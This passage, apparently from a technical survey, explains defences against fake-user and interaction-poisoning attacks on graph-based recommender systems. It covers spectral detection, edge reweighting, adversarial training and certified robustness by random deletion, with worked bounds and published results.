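An attacker can vary the fake users, but they all have to promote the same items. In their 2025 paper on contrastive recommenders, Wang, Gao and colleagues propose a defence called Spectral Irregularity Mitigation (SIM), which checks the item embeddings for signs of this shared promotion.

Most genuine items follow a limited number of broad patterns in taste, so a few leading directions of the embedding space describe them well. A promoted item has links to an unnaturally wide mix of users and may not fit these patterns. SIM rebuilds each item's embedding from the k leading directions alone and measures the error $\epsilon_i$, the distance between the original and the rebuilt version. It flags item i if

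$$
\epsilon_i\ge\mu+\gamma s ,
$$

where μ is the average error, s the standard deviation and γ a setting. With an average of 1.0, a standard deviation of 0.2 and γ = 3, SIM would flag items with an error of at least 1.6.

SIM keeps the flagged items in the data. In the next pass, it finds the m users whose embeddings are most similar to each flagged item and adds their average similarity to the training loss. This pushes the item away from its closest users, who are most likely to see it. The platform repeats the check after every pass.

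To support the idea, Wang, Gao and colleagues attacked XSimGCL with CLeaR and plotted the errors on DouBan, Epinions and Gowalla. Target items had clearly larger errors than normal items on all three datasets. The researchers expect the method to work less well on models such as LightGCN, where one direction dominates so strongly that even normal items fit poorly. If so, contrastive learning would make promoted items easier to detect, whether or not it also helps attackers promote them.

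Unusual embeddings can also have innocent causes. If the errors followed a bell curve, a threshold of three standard deviations would flag about 55 of Gowalla's 40,981 items even without an attack. Some of these would probably be niche products with an unusual but genuine audience, and SIM would push them away from that audience.

### Giving less weight to unlikely interactions

*On the Vulnerability of Graph Learning-based Collaborative Filtering* offers a defence for the case where an attacker changes a real user's interactions. The false interactions in its experiments tended to connect users and items whose embeddings were far apart. A camper's history might suddenly include several romance novels, for example. The defence reduces the weight of such interactions during message passing:

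$$
\eta_{ui}=\frac{\lambda}{\max\bigl(\lambda,\lVert e_u-e_i\rVert\bigr)},\qquad
e_u^{(k+1)}=e_u^{(k)}+\frac{1}{d_u}\sum_{i\in N_u}\eta_{ui}\bigl(e_i^{(k)}-e_u^{(k)}\bigr).
$$

Here $d_u$ also counts the user's own node, and the weights η are recalculated at each layer. An interaction keeps its full weight if the user and item are at most λ apart. With the default λ = 2, an interaction at a distance of 5 has a weight of 0.4, so its pull on the user is 0.4 × 5 = 2. No single item's pull can exceed λ, however far it is from the user. For a user with 34 interactions, a false one can therefore move the embedding by at most about 0.06 per layer.

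This limit leads to a guarantee. Let ε be the largest share of any node's interactions that the attacker may change, and $\Delta_k$ the largest shift in any embedding after k layers. The researchers prove, for an attacker who adds interactions, that

$$
\Delta_{k+1}\le2\lambda\varepsilon+3\Delta_k .
$$

The first term covers the false interactions and the changed weights of the old ones, and the second covers shifts that the node and its neighbours already had. The lookup table doesn't change, so $\Delta_0$ is 0. The shift is then at most 2λε after one layer and 8λε after two. LightGCN averages the starting embedding and the two layers, which gives (0 + 2 + 8)/3 = 10/3 times λε. If the item's embedding has length 1 and stays where it is, the same limit applies to the logarithm of the score $z_{ui}=\sigma(\hat y_{ui})$:

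$$
\bigl|\ln z'_{ui}-\ln z_{ui}\bigr|\le\tfrac{10}{3}\,\lambda\,\varepsilon .
$$

With the defaults, λ = 2 and ε = 0.6, the bound is 4. The score could therefore grow by a factor of e⁴ ≈ 55, for example from 0.01 to 0.55, enough to move an obscure item to the top of a list. To guarantee that a score at most doubles, the platform would have to lower λ to about 0.35.

The assumption about length doesn't fit the default well either. If all embeddings had length 1, no two could be more than 2 apart, so the defence would never reduce a weight. The embeddings in the experiments were presumably longer, which makes the bound even looser.

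In practice the defence did much better than the bound. These are the average deviation rates when the attacker planned on a surrogate LightGCN, where values closer to zero mean a weaker attack:

| Victim model | LastFM | Gowalla | Yelp2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | −0.817 | −0.697 | −0.654 |
| SGL | −0.412 | −0.286 | −0.249 |
| LightGCN with reweighting | −0.180 | −0.106 | −0.089 |

On LastFM, the attack could move an item from 10th place to about 2nd without the defence, but only to about 8th with it. No attack on the defended system counted as successful.

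However, the attacker planned against ordinary LightGCN and didn't adapt to the new weights. Someone who knew the rule could search only for changes that it doesn't penalise, although these might be less effective. The researchers also didn't retrain the model on the changed graph. Retraining would pull the user and item of each false interaction closer together, shortening the distance the defence relies on. Fake users would probably be hard to catch for the same reason, because they have no embeddings until the model is retrained.

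Lowering λ makes the model harder to manipulate but reduces its recall, and the researchers chose λ = 2 as a compromise. At λ = 0, no messages pass and only the lookup table remains, as in matrix factorisation. Changing the graph then has no effect until the platform retrains, but users lose the benefit of the graph. At any setting, the rule gives less weight to a genuine purchase that is out of character, such as a present for someone else.

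### Training the model to withstand changes

Adversarial training doesn't try to identify anyone. It trains the recommender to keep working when its embeddings change slightly. In a common form, the platform minimises

$$
\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}(\theta)+\mu\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}(\theta+\delta),
$$

where δ is the most harmful change of length at most ε, and μ is a weight. SharpAP applies the same idea on the attacker's side.

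Adversarial training has a weakness against poisoning because the loss it makes robust includes the fake interactions. The model learns to rank the target item highly for fake users, even when the embeddings change. Adversarial training could still help by preventing a few unusual interactions from having a large effect.

How much accuracy robust training loses depends on ε, the limit on the changes the model is trained to withstand. Suppose two books score 2.0 and 1.9 for a reader. If changes within that limit can shift each score by 0.2, they can reverse the order of the books. Training would have to widen the gap to keep the order stable, and the model may lose the ability to make such fine distinctions. A small ε preserves them but offers less protection.

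*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* tested three defences on MovieLens-1M in 2026. PamaCF changes the embeddings during training, by an amount adjusted to each user. APT adds the platform's own fake users, which are designed to make the recommender more robust. PCA, an older method, detects fake users and removes them from the training data. All three weakened the attacks, but SharpAP, the paper's own attack, still reached more users than the attacks it was meant to improve on.

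### Guarantees from random deletion

Most of these defences could fail against an attack that their designers didn't foresee. Certified robustness aims to end this contest with a mathematical guarantee that holds for every attack within a given budget. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, obtain one by deleting data at random:

1. The platform makes many copies of its data. In each copy, it deletes every user's whole history with probability $p_n$ and each remaining rating with probability $p_e$.
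2. It trains a separate recommender on each copy.
3. Each recommender votes for a few items for the user, and the items with the most votes form the final list.

If the attacker adds ρ fake users with at most τ ratings each, all of their ratings disappear from a copy with probability

$$
\hat p=\bigl(p_n+(1-p_n)\,p_e^{\tau}\bigr)^{\rho}.
$$

Recommenders trained on copies without fake users vote as they would have without the attack. With $p_n$ = 0.9 and $p_e$ = 0, two fake users are both absent from 81% of the copies. Suppose each recommender casts one vote, and before the attack a tent got 80% of the votes and a lamp 10%. After the attack, the tent would keep at least 0.81 × 80% ≈ 65%. Even if every other copy voted for the lamp, it would get at most 0.81 × 10% + 19% ≈ 27%, so the tent is certain to stay ahead. With ten fake users, only 35% of the copies are clean, and the guarantee no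 longer holds.

Lai, Zhu and colleagues tested the method on MovieLens-100K, with ten recommendations per user and at most ten ratings per fake user. The base recommender, SAR, isn't a graph neural network. It recommends items similar to those the user has already chosen. They measured certified precision, the share of recommended films that are certain to be in the user's held-out data whatever the fake users do. PORE is an earlier certified method.

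| Fake users | PORE | Bi-smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 1.8% |

Ten fake users are about 1% of this dataset's users, the share usually assumed in attack research. Against that many, the method's guaranteed minimum is less than one good recommendation for every five users. This is a worst-case figure, and a real attack would probably do less damage.

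A strong guarantee requires deleting most of the data from every copy, which can make each recommender less accurate. The clearest measurements of this loss come from the same paper's tests on citation networks. On Cora-ML, a setting with strong guarantees classified 78.4% of papers correctly without an attack, compared with 81.6% for an ordinary GCN, and guaranteed correct classification for 53.3% with ten injected nodes. On Citeseer, it was slightly more accurate than the GCN. But a recommender has to keep several items ranked above the rest of the catalogue, whereas a classifier only has to keep one class ahead of a few others. Certification also takes a lot of computation, as Lai, Zhu and colleagues used 100,000 random copies to certify the recommender.

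The guarantee keeps a certain number of good items on a user's list, but it doesn't limit who sees the item an attacker is promoting. If two of ten recommendations are guaranteed to stay, the attacker can still compete for the other eight places.
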